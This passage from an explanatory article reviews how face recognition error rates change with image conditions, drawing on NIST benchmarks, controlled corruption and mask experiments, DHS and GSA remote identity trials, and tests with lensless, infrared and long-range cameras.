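| Mugshot and mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
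| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.23% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border, heads turned at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.96% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.35% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border and kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.78% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

At the same FMR, Neurotechnology's algorithm has an FNMR 17 times as high with kiosk images as with mugshots. Twelve years of ageing in adults barely affects the algorithm. A turned head raises its FNMR fivefold, but the best algorithm's FNMR in that category is only 0.24%, so differences in pose are no longer a serious obstacle for the strongest software. In an extreme case from Grother's slides, algorithms used a full-profile photograph to pick him out of a gallery of 12 million other people.

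The choice of algorithm matters more when images are worse. The median FNMR is about twice the best on mugshots but 17 times the best on border pairs. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, an algorithm with an FNMR of 1.08% on border pairs ranked 112th in March 2026. On kiosk images, even the best algorithm rejects one genuine pair in 30. Some of those images may have lost too much detail, and in others the software may have picked a face in the background. The published rates do not separate these causes.

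Each rate in the table also assumes that the system achieves the stated FMR on that kind of image. A service that sets its threshold on mugshots may not achieve that FMR on kiosk images. Grother describes face recognition as working within a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable pose, lighting, blur, resolution and other conditions. Outside it, both FNMR and FMR can rise. His slides show both increasing as heads turn away from the camera. They also show two different people receiving a high score when a 32 by 24 pixel image is compared with a 142 by 142 one. One poor image mostly lowered the score in the clustering experiments, but Grother's examples show that developers cannot count on a poor probe to produce a low score.

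### The 2021 airport simulations

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) simulated aircraft boarding as a 1:N search. The researchers built 567 galleries of 420 travellers from photographs taken on entry to the United States, and searched them with photographs taken on exit. The most accurate algorithm missed 0.13% of people when each traveller had one entry photograph, and 0.02% when many had several.

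An algorithm from NEC, which then supplied the US boarding system, was still among the five most accurate on mugshots. On the airport photographs, it missed about ten times as many people as the most accurate algorithm. NIST received the NEC algorithm in 2018 and the other in 2021, so their error rates are now out of date. But an airport that relied on the mugshot rankings of the time could have chosen its software poorly.

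### The Oxford criticism

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), of the Oxford Internet Institute, argue in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* that results like these mislead the public. They make three objections, mainly about police use of live cameras. First, they say that benchmark images are too clean, because people on a street may wear sunglasses, move, or never face the camera. NIST's mugshot search test includes webcam images from service desks, but these make up only 14% of the set, and the researchers consider even them too clean. Second, they say that galleries of up to 12 million faces are too small to predict errors in searches of hundreds of millions. Third, they say that test populations differ from the people cameras scan. For example, a British test that London's police rely on had few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody younger.

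The objection about gallery size hardly applies to verification, which involves no gallery. The objection about clean images is fair for LFW and mugshots, but not for all of NIST's photographs. A 2019 NIST study of 18.27 million operational images found that the visa, mugshot and immigration application photographs complied well with capture standards but the border photographs did not. NIST also tests video separately, and its *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) covers footage from more than 300 metres away, from raised cameras and in crowds. A near-perfect score on mugshots therefore reflects only the easiest part of NIST's testing, and it is the wrong result for a police force to quote for street cameras.

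Population is a harder problem because NIST's visa and border photographs show people from more than 100 countries in uneven numbers, and the border set leaves out children under 12. However, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* publishes error rates by age, sex and race, so buyers can look beyond the average. In Grother's slides, for example, one algorithm at a fixed threshold falsely matches about 1 in 24,000 pairs of young men born in Poland, but about 1 in 1,550 pairs of young men born in Ghana.

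None of the six comparisons in NIST's table uses selfies taken on people's own phones or reference photos cropped from pictures of identity cards, so they don't directly measure how well a bank can match one to the other. The kiosk images are probably the closest match, since nobody supervises the capture, but they come from a fixed machine in a public building.

Canmetin and colleagues want independent researchers to have secure access to data from deployed systems. In 2021, Grother and colleagues at NIST made a similar suggestion for airports. They acknowledged that they couldn't be sure how well their photographs represented real boarding, and proposed that border authorities give a laboratory both the actual images and the algorithm in use. A plan for such a test existed in 2019, but several problems, including the COVID pandemic, prevented it.

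## Controlled experiments: degrading images on purpose

NIST's kiosk photographs have a higher false non-match rate (FNMR) than its mugshots, but the two sets differ in camera, pose, lighting and framing, so comparing them doesn't show which difference causes the extra errors. A controlled experiment changes one thing at a time. Researchers add blur, noise or a drawn mask over the mouth to ordinary photographs, then compare results on the same pairs before and after. The people, their ages and their poses stay the same, so any rise in errors comes from the change.

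### Twenty corruptions at five severities

In the broadest experiment of this kind, Kang and colleagues applied 20 corruptions, each at five severities, to the photographs in LFW and tested 19 openly available models on them. For Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, the standard deviation rises from 0.08 to 0.38 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Defocus blur has a radius of 3 to 10 pixels. Pixelation cuts the resolution to between 60% and 25% of the original, and random occlusion hides 5% to 25% of the image behind ellipses.

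A model's overall score is the average of its accuracies:

Acc_cor = (1/20) × Σ_c [ (1/5) × Σ_s Acc(c, s) ]

Acc(c, s) is the accuracy under corruption c at severity s. The team also calculate a relative loss:

RCE = (Acc_clean − Acc_cor) / Acc_clean

On LFW's 6,000 pairs, the accuracy of TopoFR, a 2024 model, falls from 99.78% with clean photographs to 92.49% with corrupted ones. AdaFace falls from 99.83% to 95.20%. These drops look small partly because guessing would score 50%. TopoFR's errors rise from about 13 to an average of about 450.

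Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error increased. A score of 92.49% could mean an FNMR of 15% and no false matches, or a false match rate (FMR) of 15% and no false non-matches.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last three columns are averages over all five severities.

| Corruption | TopoFR, severity 1 | TopoFR, severity 3 | TopoFR, severity 5 | TopoFR | AdaFace | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
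| Pixelation | 99.7 | 99.6 | 95.5 | 98.6 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| Random occlusion | 99.5 | 98.5 | 95.6 | 98.1 | 98.4 | 94.6 |
| Motion blur | 99.7 | 97.7 | 81.5 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Fog | 99.5 | 97.3 | 76.7 | 93.0 | 91.0 | 92.6 |
| Defocus blur | 99.5 | 92.0 | 62.5 | 85.5 | 87.3 | 88.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 99.4 | 86.5 | 58.5 | 82.2 | 87.7 | 93.2 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 95.6 | 65.1 | 55.5 | 70.7 | 87.1 | 88.9 |

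The published AdaFace averages may be too low. Kang and colleagues report an average of 95.20%, but their results for each severity average 96.77%. For TopoFR and ArcFace, the averages calculated the same way match the published figures.

Noise does the most harm. The team suggest that face models rely too heavily on very fine detail, which noise scrambles, but they did not test this explanation separately. They say defocus blur has a negligible effect on most models, but their own results contradict this. Across the 19 models, average accuracy under defocus blur ranges from 79.7% to 94.3%, and at severity 5 from 60.5% to 84.6%.

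The ranking of corruptions depends on the chosen settings, because severity levels are not comparable across corruptions. The settings for salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, are also doubtful. Kang and colleagues give a density of 0.01% for severity 1, or about one pixel in a 112-by-112 crop. Yet that setting lowers TopoFR to 95.6%, while a similar kind of noise at 3% density leaves it at 99.4%.

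The choice of corruptions affects the ranking of models too. Five of the 20 corruptions are forms of noise, so noise makes up a quarter of the overall score. ArcFace beats TopoFR overall, by 95.2% to 92.5%, but without those five TopoFR would be slightly ahead, by 96.1% to 95.8%. A bank whose customers send blurred selfies but few noisy ones should give the blur results more weight than the noise results.

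Some models tolerate the same corruption far better than others. At the most severe loss of contrast, AdaFace is still 98.4% accurate, while ArcFace falls to 72.0% and FaceNet to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing. A bigger network is not always more robust. MobileFace, with 1.2 million parameters, averages 91.5% under corruption, and a ResNet50 model with 40 million averages 91.2%.

### Gradual damage and sudden failure

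As defocus blur increases, TopoFR's accuracy barely changes at first and then drops steeply. From severity 1 to 5, it is 99.5%, 99.0%, 92.0%, 74.7% and 62.5%. In *Transformation Tolerance of Facial Recognition Technology and Informative Evaluation Metrics*, Nakamura (2025) found a similar pattern in five leading models as Gaussian blur increased, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. Changes in colour had no significant effect on any of the five. TopoFR also still scored 99.7% when Kang and colleagues shifted the colours.

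An average over five severities therefore depends heavily on how many of the five lie beyond the steep part of the curve. A service would find it more useful to know where its own model's performance starts to drop and how many of its images are near that point.

Nakamura also compared the models with people, using results from earlier experiments on human recognition. The best models outperformed people on lightly blurred faces, but people outperformed every model on heavily blurred ones. This suggests that heavily blurred faces still contain identity information that the models do not use, so better training could recover some of the lost accuracy.

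### Simulated ageing, expressions and head turns

Kang and colleagues also used image-generating software to make ten changes to people's appearance, which included making faces older or younger, opening or closing the eyes and mouth, turning the head, and adding makeup, glasses or a fringe. Average accuracy across these changes ranges from 94.8% to 97.5%, depending on the model, and models that do well on clean photographs also tend to do well on the altered ones. The team conclude that changes in appearance reduce accuracy less than corruptions do, and that ageing reduces it more than the other changes in appearance.

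The detailed results cast doubt on the conclusion about ageing. At the mildest severity, AdaFace's accuracy is between 96.79% and 96.86% for all eight changes to age, eyes, mouth and head position. Slight ageing, a slightly open mouth and a slight turn of the head all lower accuracy by the same three percentage points. The most likely explanation is that the editing software rebuilds the whole face and slightly alters the person's identity each time. Makeup, glasses and fringes, which the team added with different software, leave AdaFace at about 99.7% at the same severity. Averaged over all five severities, AdaFace's accuracy on the age, expression and pose edits is at most 0.34 points lower than at the mildest severity.

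To check that the simulated ageing was realistic, the team tested four models on real photographs from AgeDB. AdaFace scored 95.5% on younger faces and 97.0% on older ones, close to its 96.5% and 96.6% on the simulated faces. But similar scores can have different causes, so the software may still have affected the results.

### Looser crops

A model can also fail on a sharp photograph if the software crops it differently. Sony and colleagues found that looser crops raised AdaFace's FNMR on LFW from 0.9% to 23%. Wang, Xiao and Liao (2026) went further in *Head Similarity*, giving models the whole head, including the hair, without aligning the face first. They tested on VoxCeleb2, a collection of celebrity videos.

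On aligned faces, a version of AdaFace accepted 91.4% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 0.1%. On whole heads, it accepted 7.8%. The team then trained a copy of the model by distillation, which means teaching one model to reproduce another's output. The original model received the aligned face, the copy received the whole head from the corresponding image, and training minimised

L = 1 − cos(z_original, z_copy)

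where the two z's are the embeddings. The copy accepted 91.2% of genuine pairs on whole heads, almost the same as the original on aligned faces.

The next table shows the team's results converted to FNMRs. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine pair scores higher than a randomly chosen impostor pair.

| Model and input | FNMR at FMR 1% | FNMR at FMR 0.1% | FNMR at FMR 0.01% | AUC |
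|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace, aligned faces | 5.0% | 8.6% | 17.8% | 0.987 |
| AdaFace, whole heads | 44.6% | 92.2% | 98.6% | 0.923 |
| AdaFace after distillation, whole heads | 3.9% | 8.8% | 18.4% | 0.993 |
| ArcFace, aligned faces | 7.5% | 13.0% | 21.6% | 0.977 |
| ArcFace, whole heads | 91.6% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 0.701 |

On whole heads, AdaFace rejects more than nine in ten genuine pairs at an FMR of 0.1%. Its AUC of 0.923 can make the decline look moderate because AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that no bank would use.

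The recovery after distillation shows that the whole-head images still contained enough information to identify people. In terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the divergence d was large, but λ, the error of the best available rule, was small. Retraining can fix this kind of failure, but it cannot restore detail that blur or noise has destroyed.

Wang and colleagues changed the framing and removed the alignment together, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes. The copy trained on other videos from VoxCeleb2, so it might recover less on images from an unfamiliar source.

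### NIST's face-mask tests of 2020

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, few developers had designed their software for people in masks. NIST had millions of border photographs but none of travellers wearing masks, so it drew masks on the photographs digitally. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) compared these images with unmasked application portraits, using 89 algorithms from before the pandemic.

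At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the most accurate algorithms had an FNMR of about 0.3% without masks and about 5% with the largest masks, which covered around 70% of the face. Some algorithms with an FNMR below 1% on uncovered faces rejected 20% to 50% of masked ones. In one example from NIST (2020), the FNMR rose from 1% to 43% with a medium-height mask.

Error rates varied with the mask's height, shape and colour. For the median algorithm, a mask below the nose multiplied the FNMR by about 10, one at the usual height by 25, and one reaching almost to the eyes by 36. Wide masks caused about twice as many false non-matches as rounder ones. Most algorithms also did worse with black masks than with light-blue ones, and the researchers could not explain why. They warned that a second attempt might not help a masked traveller, because the failure could be a systematic property of the algorithm.

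A second report, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), added 65 newer algorithms. Their median FNMR on masked faces was about 25% lower than the older algorithms', and some developers had cut their FNMR by a factor of ten. The best FNMRs with masks, 2.4% to 5%, were comparable to the best without masks in mid-2017.

The second report also put masks on the reference images, as might happen if an airport photographed a masked passenger at check-in and again at the gate. With a mask on the probe alone, the FMR at a fixed threshold usually fell slightly. With masks on both images, it was 10 to 100 times higher for most algorithms, while the FNMR of many algorithms fell. This agrees with the clustering experiments, in which two strangers' images became more alike when both were poor. Algorithms from two companies, Idemia and Pensees, kept a roughly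 constant FMR in every combination. Ngan and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could do this by detecting masks and comparing only the area around the eyes whenever either image shows a mask.

Later algorithms did much better. According to Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, which describes NIST's results as of 20 December 2023, the lowest FNMR was 0.60% with masks and 0.13% without. Both figures are for an FMR of one in a million, ten times stricter than in the 2020 reports. Once developers knew about masks, they removed most of the loss, even though the mouth and much of the nose stayed hidden.

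### Attempts at repair

Kang and colleagues tried several ways to make models more resistant to corruption. Three were simple changes to the image before matching, which other researchers had proposed as defences against deliberate attacks. None affected accuracy enough to matter. One model's average accuracy under corruption was 91.17% without these changes, 91.19% after reducing the number of brightness levels, 90.93% after JPEG compression, and 90.71% after random resizing and padding.

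Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, lowered accuracy. The seven models trained this way scored 84.6% to 94.9% on clean photographs and averaged 73.9% to 82.8% on corrupted ones. One scored 72.4% under random occlusion, while an ordinary model with a similar loss function scored 94.1%. On salt-and-pepper noise, however, the adversarially trained model scored higher, at 68.3% compared with 64.7%.

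The team also tested three programs that restore damaged faces. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the 19 models.

| Corruption | GFPGAN | CodeFormer | DiffBIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | +20.7 | +22.3 | +18.0 |
| Gaussian noise | +8.9 | +8.2 | +4.0 |
| Motion blur | −0.2 | +0.3 | −2.8 |
| Fog | −0.1 | −0.7 | −7.1 |
| Random occlusion | −1.2 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
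| Defocus blur | −1.3 | −2.8 | −7.6 |
| Reduced contrast | −1.6 | −2.2 | −10.5 |

The published changes probably come from a single severity, because for some models, adding the gain on salt-and-pepper noise to the average accuracy would exceed 100%.

Restoration helps with noise but does little or no good for other corruptions. The benefit also depends on the face model. Averaged across all corruptions, GFPGAN raises the accuracy of SphereFace, one of the weakest models, by 7.8 points but lowers AdaFace's by 2.1. On defocus blur, AdaFace loses 10.6 points. Restoration fills in plausible detail that may not match the person's face, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it can distort the features a good model relies on. They report only accuracy, so it is unclear whether restored faces cause more false matches.

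A service could restore only noisy images, but it would first need a reliable way to detect noise. It would also need to test the restoration program with its own face model, since a program that helps one model can harm another.

General models that accept both images and text gave mixed results on corrupted faces. GPT-4o-mini was right 98.98% of the time and Qwen-VL-Plus 87.76%, while two open models scored 52.04% and 50.00%. All four percentages are consistent with a test of 98 pairs, so they are weak evidence that such a model could replace a specialised one.

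### New thresholds and combined faults

A service normally keeps one threshold for all its images. Choosing a new threshold for degraded images, as the LFW procedure does, can therefore hide errors that the service would make.

Kang and colleagues do not state how they set the threshold for the 19 open models, though for the commercial services they also tested, they chose the best threshold for each data set. If they followed the standard LFW procedure on the corrupted photographs, they reset the open models' threshold for each kind of damage, and a service with a fixed threshold could do much worse. If they kept the threshold from the clean photographs, an accuracy near 50% may only mean that nearly all the scores had moved to one side of it, and a new threshold might restore much of the accuracy.

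Wang and colleagues report the FNMR at the same FMR for each kind of input, so each kind has its own threshold. AdaFace rejected 92.2% of genuine whole-head pairs even though the threshold was chosen for whole heads. Their results do not show what would happen if a software update made a bank's face crops looser but left the threshold unchanged. The bank might reject almost everyone, or it might start accepting strangers whose hair or background resembled the customer's.

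Ngan and colleagues compared FMRs at a fixed threshold because most deployed systems use one. This showed that the FMR rose 10- to 100-fold when both images had masks. Setting a new threshold for each combination to keep the FMR constant would have hidden that rise.

Kang and colleagues describe corrupting the whole LFW collection, so both images in a pair have the same fault, whereas a bank usually compares a poor selfie with a reference that has different faults or none, as in the NIST tests that masked only the probe image. Kang and colleagues also aligned the faces before corrupting them, so their results for open models leave out cases where damage prevents the software from finding or aligning the face. NIST's mask results include such failures, because NIST gave a low score to any comparison in which an algorithm could not process an image.

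These experiments give little evidence on how separate faults combine. Nakamura tested blur together with changes in colour, but colour made no significant difference. A selfie taken in a dark room can have low contrast, noise and motion blur at once, and the phone's software may then smooth and compress it. Because accuracy falls along an S-shaped curve, two faults that are harmless on their own could together push an image past the point where the model fails. Adding up the accuracy lost to each fault separately would then underestimate the total loss.

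A fault drawn onto an image by computer also does not reproduce how a camera can react to a real one. Ngan and colleagues note that a black mask reflects less light, so a camera with automatic exposure may brighten the picture and overexpose the skin around the eyes, the only part of the face left for the algorithm to compare.

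## Trials with volunteers, phones and unusual cameras

Trials with volunteers produce new photographs of faces and identity cards. These include effects that researchers rarely add to existing photographs, such as glare on a card, a phone's automatic smoothing, or the angle of a selfie taken from below. Trials can also reveal failures in the steps before matching, which experiments on ready-made face crops skip.

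### The 2025 selfie-to-document trial

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial identity checks at the Maryland Test Facility. In one track of its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, 16 systems compared selfies with the portraits on state-issued identity cards. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, 1,632 volunteers took part, using an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22.

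DHS set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each of four measures. Paravision, one of the vendors, lists them in *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*. A failure to extract means the software could not get a usable face from an image.

| Measure | Minimum standard | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to extract, selfie | 5% | 1% |
| Failure to extract, identity card | 5% | 1% |
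| FNMR | 5% | 1% |
| FMR | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Ten of the 16 systems met every minimum standard and five met every goal, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

DHS scored each system's extraction failures and false non-match rate (FNMR) on its worst combination of state and phone, so a good average could not make up for a poor result with one phone. But the groups were small. Paravision's worst result for cards was one failure in 298 Maryland licences photographed with the Pixel. A system that truly failed on 1% of cards would have about a 43% chance of two or fewer failures in 298, which would meet the goal. Systems close to the limit may therefore have passed or failed by chance.

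Selfies caused little trouble, but some systems failed before matching, when they tried to find and crop the portrait on the card. For a couple of vendors, these failures were more common in some demographic groups than in others, but most vendors had low failure rates in every group.

Other systems failed at matching. A few had high FNMRs on all three phones, and three had FNMRs above 50%. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a researcher at the facility, said the cause might be configuration or difficulty processing the images. Since the problem appeared on every phone, a software fault is more likely than trouble with one unfamiliar camera.

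### Impostors who resemble the cardholder

DHS measured the false match rate (FMR) twice, first with random impostor pairs and then with pairs of people of the same sex, same race and similar age. The median system's FMR was about 11 times higher with similar impostors. At that ratio, a system that just met the 0.01% goal on random pairs would have an FMR of 0.11% on similar pairs, about twice the minimum standard. Biometric Update reports that seven of the 16 systems had an acceptable FMR against similar impostors, and Paravision adds that three of those seven stayed below 0.01%.

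Even good systems showed the effect. Paravision's system made 26 false matches across nearly 8 million random impostor pairs, and the other four systems that met every goal each made between 60 and 146. One of those four, from the vendor Shufti, made 50 false matches in 250,000 similar pairs, or 1 in 5,000, which is at least 11 times its rate on random pairs. A person who borrows a relative's card or buys a stolen one can choose a card whose photograph looks like them, so the FMR for similar pairs better reflects the risk of this kind of fraud.

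### The 2024 round

DHS had run a similar test a year earlier, also with 16 systems. Each of 1,633 volunteers took one controlled and one uncontrolled selfie on each of the same three phone models. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that vendors submitted software, which the researchers then ran offline on the collected images. The test therefore used real selfies but not the vendors' own apps, which might have prompted users to take a better photograph.

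Identity cards were much harder to process than selfies. On selfies, 14 of the 16 systems had an extraction failure rate below 1%, but only six did on cards. Three systems failed to extract a face from more than half of the cards. A common problem was a portrait rotated because someone had photographed the card sideways. This is a simple form of distribution shift, since the image loses no detail and software could rotate it back. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* attributes 55% of all errors to document extraction.

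Twelve systems could compare a fresh selfie with the small printed portrait on a card. Two of them rejected more than 90% of genuine pairs, but most were good at matching, and the median FNMR was only about 0.2%.

Taking less care over the selfie made little difference. Extraction failures stayed within 1% in every demographic group for 44 of 48 combinations of system and phone with controlled selfies, and for 41 with uncontrolled ones. At the matching stage, 23 of 30 combinations met the 1% limit on FNMR with controlled selfies, and 25 did with uncontrolled ones. NIST's kiosk images, also taken without an attendant, gave much higher FNMRs. People taking a selfie can see themselves on the screen, which probably prevents the tilted and cut-off faces common at kiosks.

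Differences between groups were also small for the typical system. The highest median FNMR for any group was 0.35% with controlled selfies, among Black participants, and 0.19% with uncontrolled selfies, among people aged 31 to 45. Some combinations of system and phone had more trouble extracting uncontrolled selfies of men, people over 60 and people with the darkest skin.

Vendors had more difficulty setting the threshold. DHS asked for an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and checked it on a separate set of photographs. Of 14 systems, four had an FMR at least three times the target, and five had one no more than a third of it. With demographically similar impostors, ten were too permissive and only two were in the expected range. Thresholds that vendors chose on their own images therefore often gave a different FMR on new images, even though the new images came from an orderly trial.

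One system met every benchmark in 2024, and five met every goal in 2025. But the 2024 round also counted an unusually low FMR as a miss, and without that rule three systems would have passed. An increase from three to five is weak evidence of progress, especially as different companies may have entered each year.

### The GSA study of remote identity checks

The US General Services Administration (GSA) tested complete products outside the laboratory. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people recruited across the United States between August 2023 and April 2024. Each person used their own phone in their own surroundings to photograph an identity card and take a selfie. They did this for each of five anonymised products, in random order, and never learned whether they had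 passed.

The team counted every rejection of a genuine person, whether the product failed to capture an image, rejected the card, failed to match the faces, or failed the selfie on a liveness check, which tests whether it shows a live person. The resulting rejection rate therefore covers more kinds of failure than an FNMR.

| Product | Genuine people rejected | Range the team treated as equitable | Groups outside the range |
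|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (lower) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black or African American; darkest skin tones (both higher) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

To find each range, Fatima and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of participants, with replacement. In each sample, they recorded the largest gap between any group's rejection rate and that group's rate in the original data. They used a high percentile of these gaps as the margin for every group. This method limits the risk of finding a difference by chance when comparing many groups, but it makes real differences harder to detect. Rejection rates in the smallest groups vary most from sample to sample, which widens the margin for every group.

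"Equitable" here means only that the study could not distinguish a group's rejection rate from the average. With Badger, one group could have had a rate of 7% and another 22% without either counting as different. Only 576 people reported the darkest skin tones, and their rejection rate was close to the upper limit for three products besides Dingo. Four of the five products may therefore have worked less well for them, although the evidence is firm only for Dingo. The margins do not measure uncertainty in the overall rates. For Marmot, a sample of this size would give the overall rate to within about one percentage point.

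Even the best product rejected one genuine person in ten, while the median FNMR in the 2024 DHS round was 0.2%. Poorer images from ordinary homes may explain part of this gap, but the other checks could explain most of it. In the 2024 liveness tests, which Biometric Update also describes, the median "active" system, which usually records a video, accepted only 85% of genuine users. The error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people. Document checks also reject genuine people. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of seven products met the 2025 goal for false rejections of genuine cards.

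The GSA figures therefore measure how often an identity check fails honest people, not how much distribution shift harms the face matcher. Three of the five products used matching algorithms that NIST had tested, but NIST's results could not have predicted failures in the rest of the process. GSA planned to analyze which step rejected the most people and whether newer or more expensive phones did better, which would help separate the causes.

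### Cameras without lenses

Some cameras produce images unlike any in a face model's training data. A lensless camera replaces the lens with a patterned mask about 2 millimetres in front of the sensor, which makes the camera thin and cheap. Light from each point in the scene spreads over the sensor in a known pattern, so the raw recording looks nothing like a face. Software then reconstructs a picture, which often has blur, false colours and dark edges.

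Kim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *LFD*, photographed 104 people with one such camera, indoors under nine lighting arrangements and outdoors at two locations. They trained three copies of the same face model. The first learned from ordinary photographs and the second from the same photographs after a simulation of the lensless camera. The simulation follows the formula

Y = P ∗ X + N

where X is the photograph, P is the pattern that a single point of light makes on the sensor, ∗ stands for convolution (spreading every point of the photograph into that pattern and adding up the results), and N is random noise. The software then reconstructs a picture from Y. The third copy learned from real lensless images of 60 of the volunteers, and the team tested all three on the other 44.

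The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The "hard" subset combines poor or outdoor light, turned heads, sunglasses and longer distances.

| Training images | Indoor, easy | Indoor, all | Outdoor | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.884 | 0.830 | 0.625 | 0.599 |
| Simulated lensless | 0.906 | 0.855 | 0.660 | 0.626 |
| Real lensless | 0.946 | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.778 |

Outdoors, training on simulated images raised the AUC by 0.035, while training on real images raised it by 0.183. The formula describes the mask well, but a simulated scene ends at the edge of the photograph, whereas a real sensor also receives stray light from the surroundings. This probably explains the small gain from simulation. In a test of a lensless camera with a different mask, on only four people, the model trained on simulated images did slightly worse than the one trained on standard photographs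 (0.800 against 0.811). Altered photographs are therefore an uncertain substitute for images from a new camera, even when researchers know its optics.

Part of the gain from real images may come from familiar surroundings. The 44 test subjects were new to the model, but they followed the same routine as the 60 training subjects, with the same lamps and at the same two outdoor locations. Accuracy might be lower for a lensless camera used in another city.

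Lighting mattered more than pose or expression. The model trained on real lensless images had an AUC of 0.940 with a lamp in front and 0.830 with a single lamp to the far right. Its AUC was still 0.904 for faces in full profile and 0.937 for people in sunglasses.

As with the whole-head images, a model can have a high AUC and still have a high FNMR. *VTF900* (2026) tested matching between ordinary and thermal images of about 900 people. One model had an AUC of 0.947 on turned faces but rejected 64% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 1%. The best lensless result in the table has almost the same AUC, 0.946.

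Kim, Khan and colleagues also compared lensless probes with ordinary webcam references, as a service would if it changed its cameras but kept its stored photographs. On easy images, a model trained on standard photographs had an FNMR of 22.7% at an FMR of 0.05%. When both images came from the webcam, the FNMR was 6.2%.

### Infrared and thermal cameras

Near-infrared cameras record light just beyond the visible range and can work in the dark with a lamp whose light people can't see. The stored reference is usually an ordinary colour photograph, so the two images come from different parts of the spectrum.

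In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2026) tested how well models match such pairs. EdgeFace is a small face model trained only on colour photographs. xEdgeFace is the same network after further training to match images from other sensors. Qwen3-VL-8B is a general model that accepts images and text. The table gives the FNMR at an FMR of 1%, and each row is based on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 impostor pairs.

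| Probe camera and data set | EdgeFace | xEdgeFace | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared, MCXFace | 0% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Near-infrared, CASIA | 0.2% | 0% | 64.9% |
| Short-wave infrared, MCXFace | 0.5% | 0.2% | 87.0% |
| Thermal, MCXFace | 69.7% | 18.0% | 96.0% |
| Thermal, Polathermal | 66.4% | 2.3% | 74.6% |

A near-infrared face looks much like a grey photograph, and EdgeFace handled such images almost perfectly without having trained on any. A thermal camera records heat from the skin, and EdgeFace rejected two thirds of genuine pairs when given thermal images. How much a new sensor reduces accuracy thus depends on whether it preserves the features that the model uses. Much of the thermal loss was recoverable. After training on 25 people from Polathermal, xEdgeFace rejected only 2.3% of genuine pairs from 35 others.

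The near-infrared figures are encouraging, but an FMR of 1% is high for a bank. *Private Face Recognition Training Dataset Publication via Identity-Decoupled and Geometry-Preserving Face Distillation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results on LAMP-HQ, a collection with more varied poses. A model trained with the AdaFace loss scored 95.00% there in an LFW-format test. Adding 50 images each of 150 people, half of them near-infrared, raised the score to 97.48%, roughly halving the errors. The model had trained on a smaller collection of faces than EdgeFace had, which may also explain part of the difference from the CASIA result.

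### Faces at 100 metres

Long-range cameras change the number of pixels on a face. For *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) recorded 70 volunteers in a setting modelled on border control. The volunteers first filmed themselves indoors with a phone, and those videos supplied the references. They then walked along an outdoor path about 100 metres from the cameras. They did this in two sessions several weeks apart, in sun, cloud and rain.

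The team tested four face models and set each threshold to give an FMR of 1% on IJB-C.

| Camera, about 100 metres away | Average face size | Distance between the eyes | Result for the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third floor, optical zoom | 210 × 250 pixels | 55 pixels | FNMR 0.4% to 1.8% |
| Ground floor, no zoom | 18 × 22 pixels | 4 pixels | FNMR about 20% at best |
| Third floor, no zoom | 18 × 22 pixels | 4 pixels | Equal error rate 37% to 44% |

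The two third-floor cameras recorded the same people from the same building. With zoom, the models rejected fewer than one genuine pair in 50. Without it, they did little better than guessing, which would give an equal error rate of 50%. The extra errors came mostly from the loss of pixels, not from distance or weather. A stricter threshold, set for an FMR of 0.1% on IJB-C, raised the FNMR with zoom only to between 0.6% and 2.5%.

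The ground-floor result of 20% required combining 40 video frames of the walker with ten frames from the phone. At 100 metres, a camera ten metres up looks down by only about 6°, so its height is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the two floors, although Komaty and colleagues say that models fail from raised viewpoints.

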